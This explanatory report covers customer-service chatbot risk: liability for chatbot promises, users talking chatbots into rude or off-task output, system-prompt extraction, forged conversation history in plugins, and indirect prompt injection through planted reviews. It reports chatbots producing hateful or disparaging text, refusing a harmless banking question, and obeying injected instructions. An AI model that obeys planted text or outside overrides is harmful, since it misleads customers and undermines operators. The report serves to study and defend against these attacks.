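Hinojosa argues that businesses should be liable for what their customer-service chatbots promise, and that they can already be held liable under apparent authority. The business chooses to use a chatbot, sets its instructions and can monitor its answers. The customer has no way to tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one. If the business could disown the bad promises, it would keep the savings from automation while customers paid for the errors, and it would have less reason to buy a better system. The Autopian likewise argues, in Quinn's case, that a dealership can't replace a person who makes offers with a machine and then treat the machine's offers as meaningless.

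Hinojosa also considers the objection that liability would discourage companies from trying new technology. She replies that companies have always been responsible for junior employees and automated checkouts, and that innovation which works only by shifting costs to customers does not deserve a subsidy. She would not let companies escape liability through standard disclaimers either.

This is a good argument for a customer like Giacomelli, who received a plausible offer through an official channel and did nothing to cause the error. It works less well for the UK customer in Hinojosa's opening example. Apparent authority protects people who reasonably believe that a representative may make the offer. Someone who spends an hour talking a chatbot into a bigger discount has good reason to doubt that the shop agreed to it. The economic argument also changes, because the customer could have prevented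 the problem simply by stopping. Hinojosa concedes that the customer's actions made that dispute easier to resolve, but she doesn't say how her rule would treat engineered offers in general.

Jalopnik supports holding BMW Toronto to Quinn's offer but calls the Tahoe case a very different situation because Bakke had tricked the chatbot.

It is harder to say whether the operator is bound when a customer bargains hard but honestly. Giacomelli made his counteroffer to see what would happen, and few people would call that manipulation. A customer who mentions a competitor's lower price and gets 15% off has done what people do with human salespeople every day. If the competitor's price is real, the discount is plausible and the shop let customers negotiate with the chatbot, the shop should probably have to honour the discount. How the customer got the offer can matter more than its size. Fraser's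 discount was smaller, but he got it by impersonating a manager.

The reasonable reliance test also does not protect some people who have done nothing wrong. Sixth Tone mentions a Chinese security guard to whom an AI offered a 100,000 yuan contract for his poetry and gave a date for the signing. The deal never materialised. Someone in his position has not manipulated the chatbot and may sincerely believe the offer, particularly if they have little experience of chatbots. But the test is what a reasonable person would have believed, and the Hangzhou court did not consider it reasonable to rely on a chatbot's promise of the same sum. If the user gave up a job because of the offer, they would have to show negligence to recover the lost wages, and they would still not get the 100,000 yuan.

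## How do users get the chatbot to say embarrassing things?

The customer who got an 80% discount code from a British shop's chatbot wanted money and spent about an hour getting the code. Other users want a joke, a screenshot or free programming help. Some have to be just as persistent, but others get what they want simply by asking.

### DPD's chatbot writes a poem

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a classical musician in London, was using the delivery company DPD's chatbot to try to find a parcel. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* that the chatbot failed to connect him with a human, so he asked it for a joke and then a poem. The poem described a useless chatbot named DPD that could not track parcels, and ended with everyone rejoicing when the company shut it down. The chatbot said it was not allowed to swear,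 but swore when Beauchamp asked it to. According to TechInformed, he also asked it to recommend better delivery firms, and it called DPD "the worst delivery service in the world".

None of this took any technical skill. DPD blamed an error after a system update the day before and disabled the AI part of the chatbot. The company didn't explain what the update had changed, so the chatbot may have lost some of its instructions or failed to follow them.

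### Why asking again works

Providers train their models to do what the user asks. A request for a rude poem about a delivery company is harmless in itself, and a general assistant such as ChatGPT should probably write it. Only the operator has a reason to object. The operator has just a sentence or two in the system prompt to counter the model's strong trained habit of complying, or nothing if it never thought of poems.

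The system prompt also stays the same length while the conversation grows. After 40 messages of banter, most of the context is banter, and the model will most likely produce more of it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues (2024) in which models drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Li and colleagues suspect that the model gives the system prompt less weight as the rest of the context grows.

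*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) measured the effect over 50 turns. A simulated user gave 11 models a single rule about style or format in the first message and then asked ordinary questions. By the last turn, the models' success at keeping the rule had fallen by 26% on average, even though the user wasn't trying to make them break it. In a variant where a new rule replaced the old one every few turns, success returned to its starting level after each change, so the models could evidently still follow a recent rule late in a conversation. The 26% may not apply to a typical shop's chatbot, because the rules came from the user rather than a system prompt and ten of the models were open-weight.

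Pressure from the user adds to the drift. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested this with medical questions by suggesting a wrong answer at every turn. The model could switch to the wrong answer after any suggestion, so the risk accumulated over the conversation. The accuracy of Llama 3 70B, an older model, fell by 17 to 29 percentage points on three sets of questions. The same thing probably happens when a user keeps asking for an insult, though the experiment didn't test that.

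The topic of conversation also matters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity during simulated conversations with no system prompt. The models stayed close to their usual assistant role in conversations about coding or writing, and moved furthest from it in those that resembled therapy or philosophy. Few customers discuss philosophy with a delivery company's chatbot, but a bored one might well ask it whether it likes its job.

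The instruction hierarchy, the trained tendency to put the operator's instructions above the user's, is meant to counteract all this, but it worked poorly in early 2025. Most of the models in *Control Illusion* (2025) followed the higher-ranked instruction in only 9.6% to 45.8% of conflicts. *IHEval* (2025) found no noticeable improvement when the ranking was explicitly explained to the models.

Newer models do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on messages that asked for something the system prompt ruled out. On average, the models followed the operator's rule in 84.6% of cases. They did so in 96.4% of cases for rules against disparaging someone and 97.1% for rules about staying on permitted topics, the two kinds of rule DPD would have needed. The choice of model matters a great deal, since GPT-5.4 averaged 98.3% across all the rules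 and Qwen 3 235B averaged 60.4%. The wording also matters, since compliance with one set of rules rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt also told the models to ignore attempts to override the rule.

McCauley and his co-authors work for HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products. Their test also gives the user only one message, so it measures how often a model refuses the first attempt, though a persistent user will try again.

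### Sixteen hours of Grok

A chatbot's instructions can also be the problem. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July accidentally reactivated a set of old instructions for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find which instructions were responsible. One was "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the reply, and a third was to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to follow the earlier posts in a thread even when they were hateful,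 and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown.

A system prompt normally helps keep a chatbot from simply following the direction of a conversation, but this Grok system prompt included an instruction to follow it, so users met hardly any resistance. Musk described Grok as "too compliant to user prompts".

This is xAI's own account, and the company had an obvious interest in blaming an accident. Engadget also notes that some of the posts were unprovoked, which manipulation by users can't explain. xAI promised to publish the new system prompt, which would at least let outsiders see what Grok's instructions are supposed to be.

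Grok could search X, as Willison (2025) described that same week, and it could publish, so it was not an answer-only chatbot. But this harm came from its words alone. A shop's chatbot with the same instructions could write the same sentences, although only one customer would see them unless somebody shared a screenshot.

### A customer who manipulated nothing

In January 2025 the financial technology commentator David Birch asked Virgin Money's chatbot whether he could merge two of the bank's tax-free savings accounts. The chatbot told him not to use words like "virgin" and warned that it would not be able to continue the chat. Hogg (2025), in *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*, reports that the bank apologised, removed the chatbot and confirmed that he could merge the accounts.

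The chatbot probably had a filter against offensive language that reacted to the word "virgin" in the bank's own name. Virgin Money said that the problem involved more than an exception for a single word, but did not say what else. The chatbot was an older one that used basic language processing, and the bank's newer assistant, Redi, did not make the same mistake.

Birch had asked a polite question about his savings. His screenshot was milder than Beauchamp's but harder for the company to excuse, because nobody could say he had provoked the chatbot's answer. An operator that responds to manipulation by blocking more words will probably get more complaints like his.

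### A water bottle seller that writes code

News stories show what can happen but not how often. Kaya and colleagues, who counted the websites with chatbot plugins, also ran a controlled experiment. They built a copy of a typical plugin chatbot on their own computers, gave it 35 product pages from a water bottle maker, and told it to act as a sales agent. Then they tried to make it write a short computer program, a task unrelated to selling bottles.

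The researchers used 11 models: five from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and three from Google. They tested each model with three system prompts. The loosest was based on a template found in 36% of the system prompts they had collected from real websites. It told the chatbot to be a helpful sales agent but set no strict limits on unrelated tasks. The second, based on another common template, ruled out tasks unrelated to the chatbot's role. The third also explicitly ruled out programming. They ran every combination ten times.

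The paper's text says ordinary user messages succeeded about 20% of the time under the loose prompt, but its detailed results show 11 successes in 110 runs, or 10%. All 11 came from Google's models, ten of them from Gemini 2.0 Flash. No ordinary message succeeded with any model under either of the stricter prompts.

So a stricter template was enough to stop this request, but it differed from the loose one in several ways, and the experiment doesn't show which of its rules mattered. The result is encouraging for a small operator, but the researchers were measuring the effect of common settings, not looking for the strongest possible attack. They wrote five versions of the message, chose the one that worked best in trials, and didn't test long conversations, where the chatbot's behavior might drift. The models were all released in 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may well resist better, as the results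 of McCauley and colleagues suggest, but people have also had more time to find messages that work.

Eight of the 17 plugins, in use on about 8,000 websites, undid this protection. They relied on the visitor's browser to send back the whole conversation with each new message, and they didn't check whether the visitor had changed it. A visitor could therefore make up earlier replies from the chatbot. With seven of the eight, the visitor could even add messages that appeared to come from the operator.

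| Who the message appeared to come from | Loose prompt | Prompt that forbade programming |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 10% | 0% |
| The chatbot itself, earlier in the conversation | 59% | 15% |
| The operator (OpenAI models only) | 98% | 24% |

The instruction hierarchy depends on role labels, so a model treats a falsely labeled message as more trustworthy than it is. False labels also made it much easier to extract the chatbot's instructions. The developer of the most popular plugin fixed the flaw within about two months of hearing about it. The second most popular plugin was still vulnerable when the researchers published, though it had begun to log a warning.

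The flaw also made it harder for operators to defend themselves. When the researchers tested the eight plugins, none showed the forged messages in the operator's dashboard. An operator who looked up an embarrassing conversation would have seen the chatbot's reply but not the forgery that caused it, so the chatbot would have seemed to misbehave on its own.

### What a hundred attempts can do

A low success rate protects an operator less than it seems to, because one success is enough for a screenshot. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that an attempt fails is 0.99, and the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

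1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

| Attempts | 1% chance each | 0.1% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

If a chatbot is made ten times harder to manipulate, a user needs about ten times as many attempts. That will put off someone typing by hand, but not someone with a program that sends messages automatically.

The attempts can come from many people. Users of GOV.UK Chat tried to trick it 508 times during two pilots. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, about five would have worked on average, and the chance of at least one success would have been over 99%. The real success rate is unknown and may be much lower.

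Independence is a strong assumption, as the plugin experiment shows. Under the loose prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the program in all ten runs, while nine of the other ten models refused every time. Sending the same message again to a model that has refused it therefore rarely helps, and persistent users improve their chances mainly by varying the request. In the extreme case, if one message in 100 always works and the rest never do, someone who picks one message at random and sends it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, compared with about the 63% in the table for someone who picks 100 different messages at random.

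The same arithmetic limits what an operator can learn from a test in which every attempt fails. If the true success rate were 1%, 110 independent attempts would all fail about a third of the time. The 110 failed runs in the plugin experiment are weaker evidence than 110 independent attempts would be, because they repeated one message on 11 models.

### What the embarrassment costs

Free use is the easiest cost to estimate. In an invented example, each short program costs the operator two cents in model provider fees. At that rate, a student who gets help with 50 homework assignments costs the operator a dollar. A script that sends 20,000 requests a day costs $400 a day, and its owner could resell the answers. Kaya and colleagues point out that criminals already resell access to hijacked cloud models. They think the most popular plugin probably added its explicit ban on programming because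 website owners had reported abuse.

An operator can cap its spending, but if strangers use up the allowance, the chatbot stops working for real customers. Of the 200 websites the researchers visited, 13 had run out of OpenAI credit. The researchers didn't look into the cause, so ordinary customers may have used it up.

The damage from publicity is harder to judge. One can reasonably argue that a screenshot is trivial when the user provoked the chatbot's answer. Beauchamp got the rude poem he asked for, and he could have written it himself. Nobody was deceived or lost money. On this view, the poem reveals little or nothing about DPD's deliveries.

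But the public seems to blame the company rather than the customer. Beauchamp's post got more than 25,000 likes, and the replies that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes mock the company. One user wrote that this happens when companies adopt such technology without a clue what they are doing. People who buy AI systems may be stricter still. After the Grok posts, Willison told the Associated Press that buyers "don't want surprises" of that kind.

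The harder a user had to work to get a screenshot, the less it should count against the operator. If a chatbot insults its own company the first time someone asks, the company probably never tested it, and customers may reasonably wonder what else it neglected. If the insult took 300 attempts, it reveals very little. A screenshot usually shows only the attempt that worked, so the public can't tell how many it took. The content also matters. A poem about a useless chatbot harms only DPD, and many readers enjoyed it, while Grok's posts attacked people who had nothing to do with xAI.

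There is little evidence of lasting loss. DPD's chatbot seemed to be back online by the Monday after Beauchamp's Thursday post. Virgin Money removed a chatbot that it had already planned to improve. According to Microsoft (2025), which supplies the software behind Virgin Money's assistant Redi, the bank had merged several assistants into Redi by July 2025. Neither Hogg nor Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions lost customers, but they wrote within days of the events, too early to know.

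Grok's case was by far the worst and the best documented. On 14 July, six days after the posts, xAI announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). But it lost a planned partnership with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government. The agency left xAI out when it announced its AI suppliers in early August. Two employees blamed Grok's posts, according to a WIRED report cited by The Independent, but the agency has not confirmed this.

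US senator Elizabeth Warren also cited Grok's antisemitic posts when she questioned the defence contract in September, along with its misinformation and xAI's access to government data (Senator Warren's office, 2025). Two weeks later, on 25 September, GSA (2025) announced an agreement after all, which offered Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents per organisation until March 2027. The known loss was therefore a delay of about seven weeks. A small shop could find it harder than xAI did to win back a customer, since it has no famous owner or product that governments want.

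## What can a user read out of the chatbot's context?

Some users manipulate a chatbot to read the text that the operator put in its context. The harm depends mainly on what that text contains.

### What the context may contain

The context normally contains a system prompt and material from the operator's documents. Kaya and colleagues found that many chatbot plugins use retrieval, which adds a passage to the context only if it resembles the user's question, while others copy in a whole document. Even with retrieval, users can influence which passages are added, because they choose the questions. If a shop's search index contains an internal memo about when staff may waive a fee, a customer who asks about that will probably bring that memo into the context.

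The table runs from the least sensitive content to the most sensitive.

| Content | Example | Effect of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | An instruction to be friendly and discuss only furniture | Usually little |
| Internal documents | A memo on when staff may waive a fee | Customers learn how far they can push |
| Discount codes and credentials | A staff discount code | Strangers use it until the operator cancels it |
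| Personal data | A name and address in an old complaint | Harm to someone who may never have used the chatbot |
| Another customer's conversation | A question about a medicine | Harm to someone who thought the conversation was private |

Codes and credentials rank below personal data because an operator can replace a leaked code in minutes, but nobody can take back a leaked address. The order isn't fixed, because sensitivity depends on what the leaked text contains or gives access to. A system prompt that contains a password is as sensitive as the password, and leaking a password that opens the whole customer database is worse than leaking anything in the table.

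Another customer's conversation should never be in the context, but a software fault could put it there. The model doesn't store the conversation between messages, so the surrounding software has to retrieve it each time, usually by an identification number. If the software retrieves the wrong conversation, the model receives another customer's messages. Instructing the model to keep other customers' messages secret would not help, because nothing marks these messages as someone else's.

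### Why leaving text out works better than asking for secrecy

Suppose a shop puts a discount code in the system prompt, with an instruction to give it only to customers whose delivery was late. The model needs the code in its context to follow that instruction, so it could write the code out in any conversation. Whether it does depends on how it weighs the shop's instruction against what the user has typed. A customer can get the code without any technical trick by lying about a late delivery.

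If the shop leaves the discount code out of the chatbot's context, no message can extract it. The chatbot may still make up a code, but that code will almost certainly fail at the checkout.

Secrecy is also hard to enforce because a chatbot can reveal the meaning of a text without copying it. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, tested a filter that blocks any answer containing five consecutive words from the system prompt. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the filter cut the share of attempts that revealed the prompt's meaning from 59% to 3%. When the researchers asked for answers in other languages, the filter cut that share only from 59% to 48%.

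A user can learn some instructions just by using the chatbot. If the system prompt forbids it to discuss competitors, anyone who asks about a competitor will soon find that out.

A chatbot can't use information left out of its context, so one that explains a shop's returns policy needs the policy in its context. The shop's profit margins can be left out, because no customer's answer should depend on them.

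### What 300 live chatbots disclosed

Kaya and colleagues also tested 300 randomly chosen live websites that used the most popular plugin. When they simply asked for the system prompt, 1% of the chatbots disclosed it. They then used the plugin flaw that let visitors forge earlier messages. Messages forged to look like the operator's worked on 56% of the sites, and messages forged to look like the chatbot's worked on 55%. Together, these methods produced system prompts from 219 sites, or 73%.

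The researchers had no originals to compare these with. They counted an answer as a success if it contained at least three sentences that looked like instructions to a chatbot, so some of the 219 may be paraphrases or partly invented.

About 76% of the prompts were harmless variants of templates from the plugin's developer or other sources, so they weren't worth stealing. The other 53 or so came from 18% of the sites tested. They aren't necessarily sensitive, but any prompt containing confidential information would most likely be among them.

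The 1% figure reasonably estimates what a curious customer would get by asking once. The 73% figure applies to someone who tampers with the messages a browser sends, and the plugin's developer has since fixed the flaw. Neither figure covers a user who sends more persuasive messages in the normal way.

In a controlled experiment with 11 models, messages written to extract the system prompt succeeded in 31 of 110 runs (28%) when that prompt was loose, and 25 of those successes were against Google's models. With two stricter prompts, which included a warning against divulging data, such messages succeeded once in 220 runs. But the stricter prompts didn't help against messages forged to look like the chatbot's own, which worked about 40% of the time under all three prompts.

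Four of the 17 plugins exposed the system prompt in plain text, so users could read it without manipulating the chatbot. About 1,200 websites used these four plugins in April 2025. One of the developers fixed the problem promptly.

### Did all 41 models give up their prompts?

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports obtaining system prompts from all 41 commercial models tested. The attacker was an AI agent that had up to 20 attempts per model and chose its next approach based on what had worked so far. It got an answer from 33 of the models with a single request.

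The reported extractions are less serious than they sound. For most of the models, the researchers had no original prompt to check the answers against, so they counted a success when different attempts produced similar answers. Only one model, Grok, disclosed actual text from its prompt. About 12 others gave detailed accounts of their rules. The remaining 28, or 68% of the models, described little more than their identity and general principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm.

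A model could produce that kind of description from its training, even with no system prompt. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, which the researchers attribute to training on other companies' output. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence of a real prompt, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that consistency measures agreement, not accuracy. The method does seem to work when a prompt exists. For Grok, whose prompt xAI has published, the recovered version scored 0.89 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

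Their test of defences is more informative because they wrote the system prompts themselves. They used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast.

| Defence in the system prompt | Average similarity of recovered text to original | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | |
| Plain instruction not to reveal it | 0.676 | 6.0% |
| Detailed description of known attacks and how to respond | 0.587 | 18.4% |

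With Claude Opus 4.5, the plain instruction made things slightly worse, raising the similarity from 0.600 to 0.616.

The reductions are in similarity, not in the number of successful attacks. A score of 0.587 does not mean that 59% of the prompt leaked, because even a useless answer can score well above zero. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a warehouse chatbot whose reply to an attack only offered help and asked for a product number. That reply scored about 30% for similarity to the system prompt on their measure.

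### Why secrecy instructions work in some tests and fail in others

Jawad and Brunel found a much larger benefit from a one-sentence secrecy instruction, at least in some conditions. They tested it on 30 system prompts like those used in real applications, with several collections of attacks. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini.

| Type of attack | Near-verbatim copy: without → with instruction | Meaning revealed: without → with instruction |
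|---|---|---|
| Polite requests | 26% → 3% | 78% → 47% |
| Commands to override the rules | 26% → 9% | 34% → 18% |
| A varied set of extraction methods | 61% → 49% | 59% → 51% |

Part of the difference comes from the type of attack. The instruction stopped most copying when users asked politely, but much less when they used methods that other researchers had collected for getting around such rules. Zheng and colleagues used an attacker that changes its approach after a failure, which is even harder to stop with a one-sentence instruction.

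The measured leak rate also depends on the choice of measure. If an instruction makes a model paraphrase its prompt instead of copying it, the near-verbatim rate falls sharply while the user still learns most of the content. In the polite test, copying fell by almost 90%, but disclosure of the meaning fell by only about 40%. A similarity score would barely change, because it also counts paraphrases. Neither of Jawad and Brunel's measures is perfect. In the last row, the copying rate without the instruction is higher than the rate for revealing the meaning, although a near-complete copy should also reveal the meaning.

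The newer GPT-5-mini copied its prompt in no more than 2% of attempts, even without a secrecy instruction. It still revealed the prompt's meaning in 42% to 54% of attempts, and adding the instruction lowered this to between 28% and 40%.

The tests also differ in how many chances the attacker gets. Li and colleagues count an attack as failed as soon as the service recognises and refuses it, while the agent in *Just Ask* could try again. In Li and colleagues' preliminary tests on GPT-4o, a simple attack recovered less as system prompts became longer, more structured and better defended. That fits the idea that ordinary defences work against attacks not designed to get around them, although the prompts' length and structure may explain much of the decline.

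Even the 3% in the polite test is an average over 22 requests, so someone who tries several of them probably has a better chance than that.

More elaborate wording can protect the system prompt better. Jawad and Brunel used a language model to search for protective text to add at the end of the system prompt. With that text added, GPT-4.1-mini's copying rate was at most 7% in all three tests. However, they were testing their own method, and they left conversations of several turns for future work.

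A simple instruction to keep the context secret is easy to add and will deter some curious customers, so an operator may as well include one. But the instruction doesn't make it safe to put information in the context that would do real damage if it leaked.

### The Eurostar chatbot

In 2025 Ross Donald of Pen Test Partners, a security testing firm, examined the chatbot on the train operator Eurostar's website. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes four weaknesses that Donald reported. As with the vulnerable plugins, the visitor's browser sent back the whole conversation with each message. Eurostar's software checked messages for forbidden content but verified only the latest one. Donald could therefore change the earlier messages, and he got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt and the name of the underlying model.

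The other weaknesses were in the surrounding software. The chat window treated the model's answers as web page code, so a manipulated answer could have run a script in the browser. The server also accepted made-up conversation and message IDs. Donald thought these faults together might let one user's planted content appear in another user's chat, but he did not test this. Hackaday notes that he could affect only his own session and couldn't reach other customers' data.

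Eurostar handled the report badly. According to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Pen Test Partners first wrote on 11 June and again on 18 June, and got no answer. When the firm contacted Eurostar's head of security through LinkedIn, it learned that Eurostar had changed its reporting system and had no record of the first message. At one point Eurostar suggested that the testers were attempting blackmail. Willing wrote that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing in December, but Donald wrote that he didn't know whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue.

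Nobody has shown that the chatbot exposed any customer's data, despite City AM's headline. Eurostar told the newspaper that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that customer data was behind a login.

Pen Test Partners called the findings vulnerabilities, but some people in the security field disagreed. They argued that a vulnerability lets someone cross a security boundary, for instance by reading another person's data or taking an action without permission. Donald had read the instructions of a public help service and changed what appeared on his own screen. In the critics' view, a system prompt isn't inherently sensitive, and getting past the content check of a chatbot without tools only produces different text. They accepted that the display fault was a bug, but not a serious one as demonstrated.

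The two sides largely agree about what happened, but they disagree about whether a possible future danger justifies the word "vulnerability" today. Donald himself wrote that the bigger risk would come when such a chatbot could handle personal data or account details.

For an answer-only chatbot, the critics seem right about the system prompt but less convincing about the identification numbers. Customers type private information into a chat window even when the chatbot has no tools, and a server that fails to check whose conversation it is handling could expose that information. Nobody demonstrated that this happened at Eurostar, but the flaw was still worth fixing.

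### Is a system prompt a secret?

OWASP also says that operators should not treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. In its 2025 entry on system prompt leakage, it says the real risk comes from putting things like passwords in the prompt and from relying on the prompt for work that other software should do, such as checking who may see a record.

Some of the largest providers publish their prompts. Anthropic does so for its Claude apps, and xAI has put Grok's on the code-sharing site GitHub. But these companies make money from their models, which competitors can't copy by reading a prompt. A start-up that sells a long, carefully tested prompt on top of someone else's model has more to lose if users can read it. Jawad and Brunel point to online marketplaces where people buy and sell prompts. A shop's lightly edited template would be worth little there.

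A stronger argument for secrecy is that knowing the system prompt may help an attacker with further attacks. Li and colleagues tested this by trying to make a chatbot print a fixed sentence, with and without a recovered system prompt. Even the least useful recovered prompts raised the success rate by 6.67 percentage points. However, the attack messages in the two conditions were also worded differently, so the recovered prompt may not account for the whole increase. A successful attack on an answer-only chatbot also gets the attacker only more text.

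Some instructions lose their value once customers read them. For example, a retailer might tell its chatbot to offer a 10% discount to anyone who hesitates over a purchase. If one customer posts that instruction online, many others will pretend to hesitate to get the discount. The retailer could protect the rule better by keeping it out of the model's context and having ordinary software decide when to show the discount. It might also consider whether the rule would embarrass it if published, since a user may well publish it.

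### When a chatbot discloses customers' data

While testing live websites, Kaya and colleagues found chatbots that disclosed email addresses and past customer-service exchanges. They don't report how many did so or whether anyone was harmed. They link the disclosures to the practice of customising chatbots with a website's own data. The plugins had no built-in way to filter out personal details, so that job fell to website owners, who are rarely experts.

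On that account, the mistake was giving the chatbot old correspondence without first removing the names and addresses. When a user asked something, the software supplied related text and the model answered from it, as the operator had set them up to do, so neither the search nor the model necessarily malfunctioned. A more cautious model might have declined some of the questions, but removing the details beforehand would have protected the customers whatever anyone asked.

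In other cases the surrounding software is clearly at fault. One plugin, active on more than 130 websites, connected to OpenAI directly from the visitor's browser, which exposed the website owner's access key. The key works like a password, and anyone who has it can run up charges on the owner's account. Telling the model to keep the key secret could not have protected it, because the leak didn't involve the model's answers. The developer has only partly fixed the problem.

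The best-known mix-up between users also came from ordinary software. In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI took the service offline and traced the fault to a bug in an open-source program it used to handle stored data. The titles did not come from the model's answers, so testing those answers would not have revealed the bug. A small operator can look for similar faults by having two people use the chatbot at the same time and checking that neither sees anything the other typed.

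## Can an outsider use the chatbot against its users?

Most users who manipulate a chatbot change only their own answers, but an outsider can use indirect prompt injection to change the answers other people get, including customers who asked an honest question.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a shop's AI assistant that summarises product reviews. A customer names a type of product, such as a toaster, and the assistant reads the reviews and gives a balanced overview of each model's strengths and weaknesses. It uses no tools and can't buy anything. A reviewer could still plant instructions in a review to promote one product or discredit another.

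### From a review to an answer

Suppose the shop sells three toasters and a customer asks which one is best. The software retrieves the reviews that best match the question and adds them to the model's context. One of them, a review of the worst toaster, contains instructions for the chatbot. The model may follow those instructions as if the shop had written them.

The chatbot could then give a distorted recommendation, such as praising the worst toaster and leaving out 30 complaints about overheating. Or it could tell the customer to register the guarantee through a link to a criminal's website, which asks for card details.

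A shopper who read the same review on the product page would see an odd passage written by a stranger, among many ordinary reviews. The chatbot's answer omits the reviewer's name, and the advice seems to come from the shop. Unless the chatbot cites its sources, the shopper can't tell which review the advice came from.

The attacker doesn't have to be present. One review can affect every customer whose question retrieves it, until somebody deletes it and the software updates its index.

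A dishonest review can also mislead a chatbot without containing any instructions. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested the effect of adding persuasive claims to the options a model chooses from. In shopping tasks, marketing language and claims of authority or popularity all made the models' choices less reliable. In a separate task of choosing between academic papers, naming a prestigious institution reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by as much as 32.5%. Fake reviews also fool people, so this part of the problem existed before chatbots.

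Planted instructions can also backfire. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) gave models 40 Korean documents about wireless earbuds and asked for a recommendation. One document was a blog post with repeated instructions to recommend a product, which made safety-trained models less likely to recommend that brand. This would hurt a seller who planted such instructions, but the customer would still get a recommendation that depends on something other than the earbuds. If the effect also occurs with reviews, a competitor could damage a good product by planting reviews with instructions to recommend it.

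### How many shops' chatbots read their visitors' text

Kaya and colleagues found that 15 of the 17 chatbot plugins they tested don't separate the website owner's text from text written by visitors. These plugins collect the visible text of a page, including both the product description and customer reviews, and pass it on without marking who wrote what.

Seven plugins then put the retrieved text into the context under the "system" label, which providers train their models to trust most. By the researchers' counts, these seven ran on about 12,900 websites in April 2025, nearly three quarters of the total. Only one plugin used the "tool" label, which marks the text as having little authority.

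To see how often this matters, the researchers randomly picked 100 online shops with a working chatbot from the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on their product pages. The researchers asked the chatbots on those 36 sites about particular reviews, for example why a named customer had complained. Thirteen answered with details from the reviews.

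That is 13% of the sample, and with only 100 shops the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 21%. For a shop that displays reviews, the more relevant figure is 13 out of 36, or 36%. Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots declined to discuss customers. They also looked only at reviews and comments, though outsiders' text can reach a website through guest articles or social media feeds too.

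The figures measure exposure. For ethical reasons, the researchers planted nothing on real websites, so nobody knows how many of the 13 chatbots would have followed an instruction in a review.

An operator would struggle to trace the cause of a bad answer afterwards, because the dashboards of 13 of the 15 plugins show the customer's question and the chatbot's answer but not the retrieved text. The owner of the toaster shop would see a strange recommendation and have to guess which review had caused it. Kaya and colleagues reported the risk to the developers of the two most popular plugins, but neither had done anything about it when the study appeared.

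### The test with a planted comment

The researchers planted a comment on their own copy of a water bottle shop. It was meant to make the chatbot respond to a customer's innocent question about a product by searching the web for a competing brand and showing the customer links from the results. An attempt counted as a success only if the chatbot did both.

They tried this with 11 models, ten times for each combination of settings. The table shows three ways of inserting the retrieved text, with the loose and stricter system prompts from their other experiment. The percentages are calculated from the results for each model.

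| Where the software put the retrieved text | Loose prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| In a message labelled as tool output | 13% | 6% |
| In a message labelled as the user's | 31% | 38% |
| At the end of the system prompt | 40% | 34% |

The label made more difference than the wording of the system prompt. The developer of the plugin usually chooses the label, so a shop owner who writes careful instructions may still have a vulnerable chatbot.

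The averages hide large differences between models. When the text was at the end of a loose system prompt, six of the 11 models never followed the comment, while o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it every time. Claude Sonnet 4 followed it in nine runs out of ten. Kaya and colleagues suspect that more capable models are better at following whatever is in the system prompt, including text that shouldn't be there.

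An answer-only chatbot could not have failed this test, because it has no search tool to misuse. To attack one, an outsider would have to put the link in the planted comment, and the model would only have to repeat it. That may be easier than triggering a tool call, or harder if the model tends not to repeat unfamiliar addresses. The experiment can't settle which, but it shows that current chatbot software lets a visitor's comment compete with the owner's instructions.

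### The search can filter out an attack

A planted review has no effect unless the software retrieves it. Earlier studies of manipulated product recommendations mostly skipped this step and put the altered text directly into the model's context. In those tests, the strongest attacks succeeded about 80% of the time.

In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) added the missing steps. They altered product descriptions from Amazon, ran a search over the whole collection, had a language model sort the ten best results, and passed the top five to the model that wrote the recommendation. Among products originally tenth in the sorted list, about a fifth of the altered descriptions dropped out of the search results because the added text made them less similar to what the shopper was looking for.

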